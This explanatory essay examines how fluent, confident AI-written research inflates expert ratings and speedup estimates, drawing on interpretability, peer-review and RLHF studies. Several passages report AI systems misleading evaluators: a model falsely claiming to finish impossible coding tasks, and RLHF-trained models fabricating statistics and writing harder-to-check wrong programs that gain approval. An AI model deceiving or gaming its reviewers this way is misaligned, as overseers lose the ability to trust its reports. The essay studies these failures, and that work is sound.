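# How persuasive but wrong AI research inflates expert quality ratings

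## Rating research when no one can check the answer

Expert overrating of AI research is the amount by which qualified reviewers, on average, score a piece of AI-produced research above its true quality. Fluent prose, a confident tone and a professional layout can all contribute, since a text can have them even when its conclusions are wrong. Overrating matters most where reviewers can't independently check whether a result is correct, as in much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. AI developers and governments want to know how much AI speeds up this research, and one way to find out is to have experts read and score the output.

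### A neuron for the days of the week

A neuron in a language model is a small unit that outputs a number for each piece of text the model reads, and it "fires" when that number is above zero. In 2023 a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations, such as "days of the week", for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model.

Suppose a safety team receives a two-page report from an AI system explaining that a neuron fires on the names of days. The report has a crisp summary, a table of supporting sentences and a plain conclusion, and two specialists rate it 8 and 9 out of 10. The report and ratings are hypothetical, but the neuron and the explanation are real, and the explanation is wrong. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested it on new sentences in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The neuron fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about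 a music class, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries, and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentions no day. They ran the same test on 300 explanations from the set that GPT-4 itself had scored highest. When an explanation implied that a neuron would fire, the neuron did so 64% of the time, and the explanations covered only half of the cases in which the neurons fired. Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' values to see whether the model's behaviour changed as the explanations implied, and found no evidence that the neurons played the implied causal role.

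GPT-4's scores were based on ten text excerpts per neuron, five where the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is false, but a careful reader could easily miss this, because the excerpts reveal the error only if one of the random five contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%. People who look at the same kind of evidence can miss the same errors. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that earlier human studies asked raters only whether an explanation fitted the most strongly activating inputs.

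The neuron report is interpretability research, which tries to explain what the internal parts of an AI model compute. It is also AI-assisted, meaning that an AI system produced a substantial part of the ideas, experiments, analysis or text. The report has a ground truth, an independent fact that settles whether the output is right. Here the ground truth is the neuron's measured activity, though somebody still had to design and run a test to check the report against it.

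Longer reports can fail in a similar way. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by people. One agent studied the circuit (a group of connected components) that a model uses to pick out the indirect object of a sentence. Its report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the proposed account, although by the project's own measurement the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The human expert marked the justification as insufficient. Across all 30 projects, the experts found 87 failures. An AI checker that could run the code found 67 of those and another 51 that the experts had missed, even though the experts also had the code and spent an average of 2.2 hours per project. The figure of 51 is rough, because each project had only one expert, the three experts co-wrote the paper, and many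 of the failures were missing files or broken code rather than false conclusions. Still, it suggests that reviewers with less time and only the text would miss many failures.

### Why the measurement falls to experts

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, sorts research tasks by how clearly people can judge them. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, though people may still judge it well, as when deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research is full of such tasks, because most alignment questions would be settled by seeing whether a powerful system does something harmful once deployed.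 Nobody can safely run that experiment, so researchers measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and then have to judge how much these reveal.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) calls research conceptual if people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, without experiments or formal proof. His examples include philosophy, forecasting of the far future, and the parts of alignment research that develop threat models and overall safety arguments. The definition depends on how people check the work. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it does not count because physicists could test it. Carlsmith thinks humans have a weak record of evaluating conceptual research, and he points to the persistent disagreement in these fields.

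Automatic scoring has disappointed even in interpretability, which looks more promising because researchers can open the model and measure. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that many common metrics for neuron explanations give the same score after massive changes to the labels they are supposed to check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that standard methods can yield plausible-looking explanations even for randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing.

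Researchers can also test AI explanations on models built so that the right answer is known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small networks derived from known programs, so each component's job was on record. Two people who scored AI explanations against that record agreed closely (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so experts can judge explanations well when they have the answer. But success on such networks may not carry over to ordinary trained models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best-scoring component descriptions on the artificial networks, but it got seven of ten components wrong on an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got none wrong and two partly right. Without reference answers for the Llama circuit, a team would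 have had two sets of explanations and no quick way to tell which to believe.

When no one can check the answer, people fall back on expert ratings, meaning a score or an accept/reject verdict from a qualified researcher who has read the output. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that human judgement often serves as the gold standard in the field, and show how relying on it can penalise an AI unfairly. Published work had labelled one attention head (a component that moves information between words) a "previous-token head", but their agent's experiments did not consistently support that label. The previous token got the most attention in only 42% of the 150 texts they checked. Marking the agent against the expert label would therefore have penalised it for a reasonable doubt.

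Ratings matter more because many people in AI safety want to compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capability research, the work of making systems more powerful. Carlsmith worries that AI labour will accelerate capability research while safety research still waits on slow and scarce humans. Testing this requires measuring the speedup in each field, which is the number of correct research outputs per unit of researcher time with AI, divided by the number without it. Capability researchers can often check a result quickly by training a model and running a benchmark. If the safety speedup is based on reviewers' opinions of a text, errors in their judgement affect only the safety side of the comparison.

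Alignment and capability research differ only in degree in how hard they are to evaluate. Carlsmith grants that capability research also involves taste and interpretation, and he thinks experimental alignment work is about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *can we safely automate alignment research* objected that Carlsmith underrates how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. If so, the difference is smaller still. In the same thread, Carlsmith called it very possible that capability research is inherently easier to automate. Using expert ratings for both kinds of research would not make the results directly comparable. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026), an audit of reviews at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, concludes that the same score does not mean the same thing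 for acceptance in different areas.

### Quality, overrating and noise

A simple model separates the ways in which a rating can go wrong:

*rating = true quality + overrating + noise*

True quality is the score the output would deserve from someone who knew the ground truth, on the same scale the reviewers use. Overrating is the average rating that qualified experts would give minus true quality. Noise is whatever makes one reviewer's rating differ from that average, such as mood, taste, strictness or happening to spot an error. If polish raises some reviewers' ratings more than others', the average increase counts as overrating and the differences between reviewers count as noise. Overrating can be negative, for example if reviewers marked work down for coming from an AI.

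Clear writing deserves some credit in its own right, which makes "true quality" harder to define. Reviewers overrate a paper when they treat its clarity as evidence that it is correct. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, note that the reviewing instructions at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, described quality, clarity, originality and significance separately, but the form asked for a single overall score.

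Suppose a report deserves 4 out of 10, but four reviewers give it 8, 5, 7 and 4, for an average of 6. If a very large panel would also have averaged 6, the overrating is 2 points and the four reviewers' noise is +2, −1, +1 and −2, which cancels. Averaging more ratings usually reduces noise. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of four has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the average of sixteen has a standard deviation of half a point. Averaging doesn't reduce the overrating, because every score includes it. With one reviewer, a 95% range around a score of 6 runs from about 2 to 10, which includes the true value of 4. With sixteen, the range runs from about 5 to 7 and excludes the true value, so the larger panel makes the team more certain of a wrong score.

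Research on group judgement has long distinguished the two. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), a paper on combining forecasts, describes how information that judges share creates a bias that does not shrink as the crowd grows. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) adds that common sources of error can increase agreement among observers while pulling them away from the truth. A panel's unanimity is therefore weak evidence that it has not overrated the work. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) defines a crowd as wise if its combined judgement has a smaller expected squared error than that of a randomly chosen member. The panel in the example meets this definition, because the expected squared error falls from 8 with one reviewer to 4.25 with sixteen, but no panel gets it below 4.

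Better experts may have both less noise and less shared error, but having less of one doesn't guarantee having less of the other. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) makes a similar distinction for people judging news articles. Individual lay raters were much noisier than journalists, but averaging enough lay ratings made up for the journalists' presumably smaller shared error. The study could not determine how biased the journalists were, because that would have required a standard independent of both groups.

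Peer review gives an idea of how large the noise in expert ratings can be. In 2014 NeurIPS sent 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, and from that year's data Cortes and Lawrence attribute around half of the variance in reviewer scores to subjective opinion. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference and found that about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the process had run again. These experiments measure only disagreement, so they can't detect a polished introduction that leads both committees to overrate a paper. That error is part of the half of the variance that reviewers share.

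Strict scoring rules don't correct this inflation either. Khan and colleagues keep the lower of two judges' scores because they consider crediting a false explanation more harmful than under-crediting an incomplete one. If the scores have 2 points of noise, this rule lowers the expected score by about 1.1 points for sound and unsound work alike.

### Counting what reviewers accept

Many decisions about research are yes or no, so it helps to express the same ideas as counts. Suppose reviewers judge 100 outputs, 60 of which are right.

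| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The true acceptance rate is the share of right outputs that reviewers accept as right, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accept as right, here 10 of 40, or 25%. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is a separate figure, here 10 of 64, or 16%, and it also depends on the mix of right and wrong outputs under review. If the same reviewers, with no change in skill, judged 80 wrong outputs and 20 right ones, they would accept 20 wrong and 18 right, so more than half of the outputs they accepted would be wrong.

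Overrating changes these rates by pushing more outputs over the bar for acceptance. Suppose a wrong output deserves a 4, the bar is an average rating of 5.5, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The false acceptance rate then depends on the number of reviewers as follows.

| Reviewers | No overrating | Overrating of 1 point | Overrating of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
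| 1 | 23% | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 7% | 31% | 69% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 16% | 84% |

A bigger panel is a good defence when reviewers overrate wrong outputs only slightly or not at all. But once overrating lifts a wrong output's expected score above the bar, a bigger panel makes it more likely to pass, because the best chance of stopping it is an unusually harsh reviewer, whose score counts for less in a larger average.

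### Persuasive error without intent to deceive

A persuasive error is a wrong output whose presentation makes it look right, whether or not the AI intended to mislead anyone. Deliberate deception also requires a system that tries to make the reader believe something false. Bowkis and colleagues reserve "scheming" for an agent that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and they set it aside to argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong without it. Carlsmith similarly treats sycophancy, output that plays to the biases of whoever evaluates it, as a failure that AIs can show without scheming.

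Some real cases are hard to classify. Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Most people would call that lying, but it need not serve a hidden long-term plan. The rating model gives the same result with or without such a plan because it has no term for motive. A team that proved its AI had no hidden goals would remove one danger but could still accept the days-of-the-week report.

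Intent affects how much reviewers can take on trust. Carlsmith observes that people evaluating a colleague's work often have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right, and that similar evidence about an AI may be harder to get. Without that evidence, reviewers have to rely more on the text itself.

### From a high rating to an inflated speedup

Three claims lead from a misleading report to an inflated speedup figure, and each could fail without the others.

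1. Presentation cues, the features of a text that can change without changing its correctness, raise expert ratings. These include fluency, tone, length, formatting and technical display. Trained reviewers might see through them.
2. AI output gains more from presentation than human output does. People polish their papers too, and a bonus that both kinds of work enjoyed equally would vanish when a team subtracted one average rating from the other. If experts distrust AI text, the difference could even run the other way. The drop in the scores of AI research ideas once researchers carried them out is among the evidence here.
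3. The difference enlarges estimates of AI's speedup of safety research. This holds only for estimates that use ratings, or acceptances based on them, to decide which outputs count as right, and its size depends on both acceptance rates and on how much of the work was wrong to begin with.

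## How fluency, confidence and polish raise a reviewer's rating

A reviewer can notice how a text reads in seconds, but checking whether it is right can take days. Reviewers short of time therefore rely on features that usually accompany good work. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found signs of this. Crowdworkers scored 900 short texts, most of them by language models, for overall quality, and a second group marked the errors in the same texts. Refusals to answer, which are easy to see, lowered the quality score most, while factual errors, which take effort to find, lowered it much less.

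Reviewers can reasonably rely on such features as long as they are more common in sound work than in unsound work. The four that matter most for research reports are ease of reading, a confident tone, length and detail, and technical display.

### Ease of reading

Clean grammar, a sensible order and a tidy layout make a text easier to read, and readers tend to infer from this that the author understands the subject. This is often a fair guess about human authors, who usually have to work out an argument before they can write it down clearly, but it is a worse guess about a language model, which can write a smooth paragraph about an experiment it ran badly or misread. For example, the circuit report with the −4.2% result had a readable conclusion.

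Ease of reading also shapes the reader's first impression, which can affect judgements that ought to be separate. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some responses that a model had written for a different request. Those responses deserved low marks for relevance, but their facts were as true as before, and the instructions asked raters to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked the misplaced responses as factually wrong more often. The researchers suspect that raters form an early opinion of a response, which then affects their other ratings. If so, a good first impression could lead raters to miss errors, just as a bad one seems to have led them to report errors that weren't there. This is only indirect evidence about fluency, since the misplaced responses were irrelevant rather than badly written. Fewer than 1% of the outputs had fluency errors, so the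 experiment could not show how much fluent writing raises ratings.

### A confident tone

A writer can make a text sound more confident by removing hedges, changing "may" to "does" and shortening the limitations. Readers then infer that the writer has checked the claims. That inference is reasonable if the writer sounds sure only when the evidence is strong, as a careful colleague might.

Hosking and colleagues had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, and varied the tone with instructions hidden from the raters. Some instructions asked for a cautious and uncertain response, as if the model did not know the topic, and others asked for an authoritative and persuasive one. A second pair varied complexity, asking for either short words suited to a child or long words and technical terms. Crowdworkers then marked errors in 1,500 outputs and were allowed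 to look facts up online. To estimate the true error rates, the three researchers carefully checked 300 of these outputs for each type of error. The table gives the share of outputs that each group marked as factually wrong.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
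| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The authors found errors about twice as often in assertive outputs as in cautious ones. Crowdworkers instead reported over two thirds fewer errors in assertive outputs than in cautious ones. They reported a little over half as many errors as the authors did in cautious outputs, and about a tenth as many in assertive outputs.

The cautious outputs were also shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, though Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison. A more serious weakness is that the expert raters were the authors, who knew what they hoped to find. If they split their 300 outputs evenly, each of their percentages is based on 15 errors or fewer, so the true difference between cautious and assertive outputs could be much smaller or larger than the table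 suggests. The gap between authors and crowdworkers on assertive text is too wide for small error counts to explain. The models date from 2023 and are obsolete, so their error rates don't describe current models, but readers may still respond to tone in the same way.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used questions with known answers, so it did not need experts to estimate the truth. Of its 301 participants, all American adults recruited online, 179 took part in the experiment on wording. Each read a model's answer to an exam or trivia question, with an explanation that began by describing the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Each step up in stated certainty raised the estimates. The Bayes factor was above 100 in all three versions of the experiment,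 meaning the data were over 100 times more probable if the wording mattered than if it did not.

Steyvers and colleagues also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the probabilities that the models internally assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A confident tone can thus be good evidence when it tracks accuracy, but in the ordinary explanations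 it did not track accuracy reliably.

### Length and detail

A longer report can contain more steps, numbers and references, and readers infer that more work went into it. That inference is reasonable when the details are hard to fake and somebody could check them, as with dated laboratory measurements, but not when a model writes the details to fit an answer it has already given.

Steyvers and colleagues varied length as well as tone. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, short ones had 24 to 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The longer the explanation, the more participants trusted it, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, crowdworkers preferred longer responses only until repetition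 became a problem, which suggests the effect has a limit.

People's preference for length predates language models. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists experiments in which people favoured explanations that were longer, gave more causes or even just added an empty label. It also notes that people's satisfaction with an explanation often has little to do with its accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues cite a 2023 trial by Goldberg and others that is closer to research evaluation, in which longer peer reviews seemed more persuasive and informative even when they contained the same information.

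Detail should sometimes make a reviewer less confident that a report is entirely right. If a report makes ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A reviewer who treats each added detail as a sign of care may become more confident in the report as the chance that it is entirely right falls.

### Technical display

Readers take equations, specialist vocabulary, statistics and diagrams as signs of competence, which is reasonable if they can follow the material themselves or know that someone qualified has checked it.

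Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether adding a meaningless equation to a research abstract raises its rating. He recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each rated two published abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners. He added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, from an unrelated paper, containing an equation that made no sense in context. Abstracts with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The size of the gain depended on the reader's field.

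| Field of degree | Readers | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Only the last two gains were statistically significant. The 95% range for the mathematics and science group runs from about −6 to +3 points, so a small gain is possible. The medical group, with 16 readers, is too small to support a conclusion.

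One irrelevant sentence is a mild manipulation, but it could still change decisions. A gain of 6.6 points out of 100 is about two thirds of a point out of 10. In the earlier example, where four reviewers rate a wrong output that deserves a 4 and the bar is 5.5, overrating it by that much would raise the false acceptance rate from 7% to 20%. A polished report combines many cues, but we can't simply add up their effects from separate experiments.

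Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) ran a similar experiment in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, using words in place of symbols. They paired psychological findings with good or bad explanations, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, while the bad one only restated the finding. The irrelevant neuroscience was a sentence attributing the effect to frontal lobe circuits, which explained nothing further.

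Pictures seem to have little effect on readers' judgments. Michael et al. (2013) combined data from a well-known experiment on brain images with ten new experiments and found that an image had little or no influence on whether people agreed with an article's conclusions. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* reports another experiment, in which irrelevant neuroscience text raised ratings but a brain image did not raise them further. Complex language also did not clearly mislead readers in the 2023 crowdworker study. Crowdworkers counted about as many factual errors in complex outputs as in simple ones, while the authors found fewer in the complex ones.

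### Which expertise protects whom

Most of this evidence comes from people who were not experts in the subject. Steyvers and colleagues chose exam questions that their participants would struggle to answer alone, and participants picked the model's answer in 82% of the multiple-choice responses. Persuading such readers is much easier than convincing a specialist of a false result, so these studies can show which cues people use but not how large the effect would be in expert review.

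Some of the experiments included specialists, and those in the relevant field often resisted the effect. The original neuroscience experiment had three groups: 81 novices, 22 students taking a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among the novices and, despite their course, the students, but not among the experts. The experts even rated good explanations lower when they contained irrelevant neuroscience.

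Väth and colleagues repeated the test online with 430 people at six levels of expertise, including 84 with at least a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among the less expert. People at every level rated good explanations above bad ones, though by a surprisingly small margin. Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with 13,800 participants, that found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople.

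Knowledge of the field that a display, such as an equation, comes from seems to protect reviewers. The two abstracts in Eriksson's experiment came from anthropology and sociology, so the humanities and social science graduates were closer to the subject than the engineers were. They still rated the abstracts higher when a nonsense equation was added, while the mathematics and science graduates did not. General research experience gave no protection either, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson warns that his experiment did not test whether mathematical training explains the difference between the groups, and that something else could. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at spotting the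 models' mistakes in it.

On this reading, an alignment researcher who knows the safety argument well could still give too much credit to a statistical method or proof they cannot follow. AI reports may also mislead reviewers more than the materials in these experiments did. Eriksson's equation had nothing to do with food sharing or prisoners, so a mathematically trained reader could quickly dismiss it. A wrong equation in an AI-written paper will usually be relevant to the subject, so a specialist has to work through it to find the error.

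Some of the accuracy that people credit to expertise may come from careful attention. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers who first checked a response against a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. The authors who caught so many more mistakes read the same assertive prose as the crowdworkers, but with unusual care. A reviewer with a relevant degree may get little benefit from it if they have only ten minutes for the review.

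An irrelevant cue can also narrow the gap between ratings of good and bad explanations without raising the average rating. Väth and colleagues report on a classroom exercise in which 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation from −2 to 2. Adding irrelevant neuroscience lowered the average for the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and raised the average for the bad one slightly, from −0.04 to 0.07, so the gap shrank from 0.87 to 0.21. The exercise used a single example and the results varied from year to year, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

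### What happens once polish is cheap

Polished writing used to take time and skill, so reviewers who favoured polished papers were using real information about soundness. Suppose half of all papers are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones are well polished, because careful researchers tend to be careful writers. A polished paper then has a 67% chance of being sound, and an unpolished one has a 25% chance.

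Now suppose that half of all papers are sound, and a language model polishes 95% of both the sound and the unsound ones. A polished paper then has a 50% chance of being sound, but reviewers who judge polish as they did before will still treat it as 67% likely to be sound. If people who write weak papers rely on the model more than others do, polish can even become a warning sign.

Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) examined more than 1.1 million preprints and published papers and estimated that language models had modified the text of up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) suggests that the practice has since spread to the majority of papers in that field. In *Bridging Language Barriers*, Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025) classified over a million authors as native or non-native speakers of English and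 found that the two groups had become more alike in how varied their vocabulary is. This helps researchers whose good work used to suffer from weak English, but it also means that reviewers can infer less from the prose.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether polished writing still indicates quality, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They used word patterns in abstracts to identify papers with probable AI assistance, and measured the writing's complexity by sentence and word length. Among preprints posted from 2023 to June 2024, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in papers that showed no sign of AI assistance, but a lower chance in those that did. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, so it does not depend on using publication as the measure of quality.

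Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. Their data support part of that claim by showing that complexity no longer indicates merit in AI-assisted papers, at least as reviewers judge it. But if reviewers gave the weak papers low scores, the prose did not fully disguise them. The study cannot show whether those scores were still too high, because it measures quality by the outcome of peer review. A paper that deserves a 3 and receives a 4 looks the same in such data as one that deserves the 4. The result is therefore only weak evidence that experts are fooled, though it is strong evidence that complex writing has stopped being a sign of quality. The reversal in how complexity relates to reviewers' judgments could also have other causes, such as weaker researchers using AI more heavily or reviewers disliking a style they recognise as AI-written.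 Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have identified the cause, and their detector misses authors who heavily edit the AI's text.

Easier writing also increases the number of papers. Authors who began using language models then posted 36% to 60% more preprints than similar authors who did not, depending on the repository. If the number of reviewers does not grow as fast, each paper gets less attention, and reviewers have more reason to use shortcuts. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that reviewers who stop trusting prose may rely on the author's reputation and institution instead, which would undo some of the benefit to outsiders.

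### When readers mark AI work down

The same polish can count against a text if readers learn from a disclosure, or guess from the style, that AI was involved. Some caution is justified if AI-assisted papers in a field are wrong more often, just as an editor might look harder at work from a laboratory with a history of errors. The caution becomes a bias when readers lower their ratings by more than the difference in quality justifies.

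A blanket deduction would be hard to defend on current evidence. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analysed 69,209 articles in health informatics and concluded that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of lower-quality or less serious scholarship. A deduction would also fall unevenly, penalising many researchers for getting help with their English. In the preprint data, the increase in output after adopting AI was generally largest among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who are more likely to be writing in a second language.

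To measure the penalty for an AI label, researchers can give reviewers the same text and randomly vary whether they are told that AI wrote it. Any difference in scores beyond chance is then the effect of the label. Comparing the scores of AI-assisted papers with those of other papers can't isolate this effect, because the papers differ in other ways too. The low marks that neuroscience experts gave to padded explanations don't show this penalty either, since those experts saw no label and were reacting to the content.

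Distrust of AI probably won't cancel the advantage of polish, even if the two effects balance on average. An AI label lowers the scores of all AI work, while polish probably helps wrong outputs more, since they have faults to hide. Take equal numbers of wrong outputs that deserve 4 and right ones that deserve 7, with four reviewers and a bar of 5.5 as before. Suppose that polish adds 2 points to the wrong outputs only, and that the label takes 1 point off everything. The wrong outputs then average 5 and the right ones 6, so the overall average is still the 5.5 that the work deserves. But compared with accurate ratings, the false acceptance rate rises from 7% to 31%, and the true acceptance rate falls from 93% to 69%.

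## Why training and selection leave the errors reviewers miss

Developers train language models partly on human approval, and teams that use AI for research can generate many drafts and keep the one that looks best. Both practices favour whatever reviewers rate highly, so they can increase overrating even if reviewers' skill stays the same.

### What approval rewards

The best-known way to train a model on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first rate the model's outputs or pick the better of two. Because people are too slow to rate everything, developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The language model then writes many outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

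Training makes an error rarer when raters notice it and score the output badly. An output with an error they miss scores as well as a correct one, so nothing in the training discourages that error. Training can also add hidden errors, because a model that can't find the right answer can still raise its score by replacing a visible error with a hidden one.

Suppose a model produces 100 wrong outputs, 60 with an obvious error and 40 with a subtle one. Raters accept 6 of the outputs with obvious errors (10%) and 32 of those with subtle errors (80%), so the false acceptance rate is 38%. Training could then change 50 of the outputs with obvious errors in two ways.

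| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs accepted | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 38 | 38% |
| Training corrects 50 obvious errors | 50 | 33 | 66% |
| Training turns 50 obvious errors into subtle ones | 100 | 73 | 73% |

When training corrects the errors, the model improves, and fewer wrong outputs get past the raters in total. But a wrong output is now much more likely to pass, because most of the remaining errors are subtle. When training hides the errors, the model is as unreliable as before but gets more approval. Approval rises in both cases, so a team that sees only the ratings can't easily tell them apart.

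Where automatic checks exist, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can train on those instead of reviewers' judgments. Other work still needs a human or AI judge, and training and selection based on an AI judge also leave the errors that it misses.

### An experiment with readers and programmers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested which of these happens in practice by comparing human judgements with known answers before and after training. It used two small models that are now obsolete. In the reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and an average of 34 automatic tests determined whether the program was right.

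For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. The freelancers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

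The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained to predict human judgements of similar arguments, and the other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

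Training barely improved correctness in any of the three versions, but evaluators approved of more outputs and made more mistakes.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
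| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to training removing the questions with easily spotted errors. In one version of the reading task, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model's training. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Even so, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the training, depending on the version.

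Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

The programs changed differently. One passed all four tests an evaluator had written, leaving the evaluator fully confident in it, but it passed only 26.8% of the real tests. Wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Research prose usually benefits from being easy to read, but a clearly organised program lets an evaluator find the faulty line. The presentation cues that training encourages therefore seem to depend on how raters check the work.

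Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness. Correctness rose, and false acceptance increased much less than under the flawed rewards, which suggests that those rewards caused most of the problem. They also tested a method that examines a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than chance on programs from ordinary training. A tool that detects planted deception may therefore miss persuasive errors that arise in ordinary training.

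### Stories the model never saw

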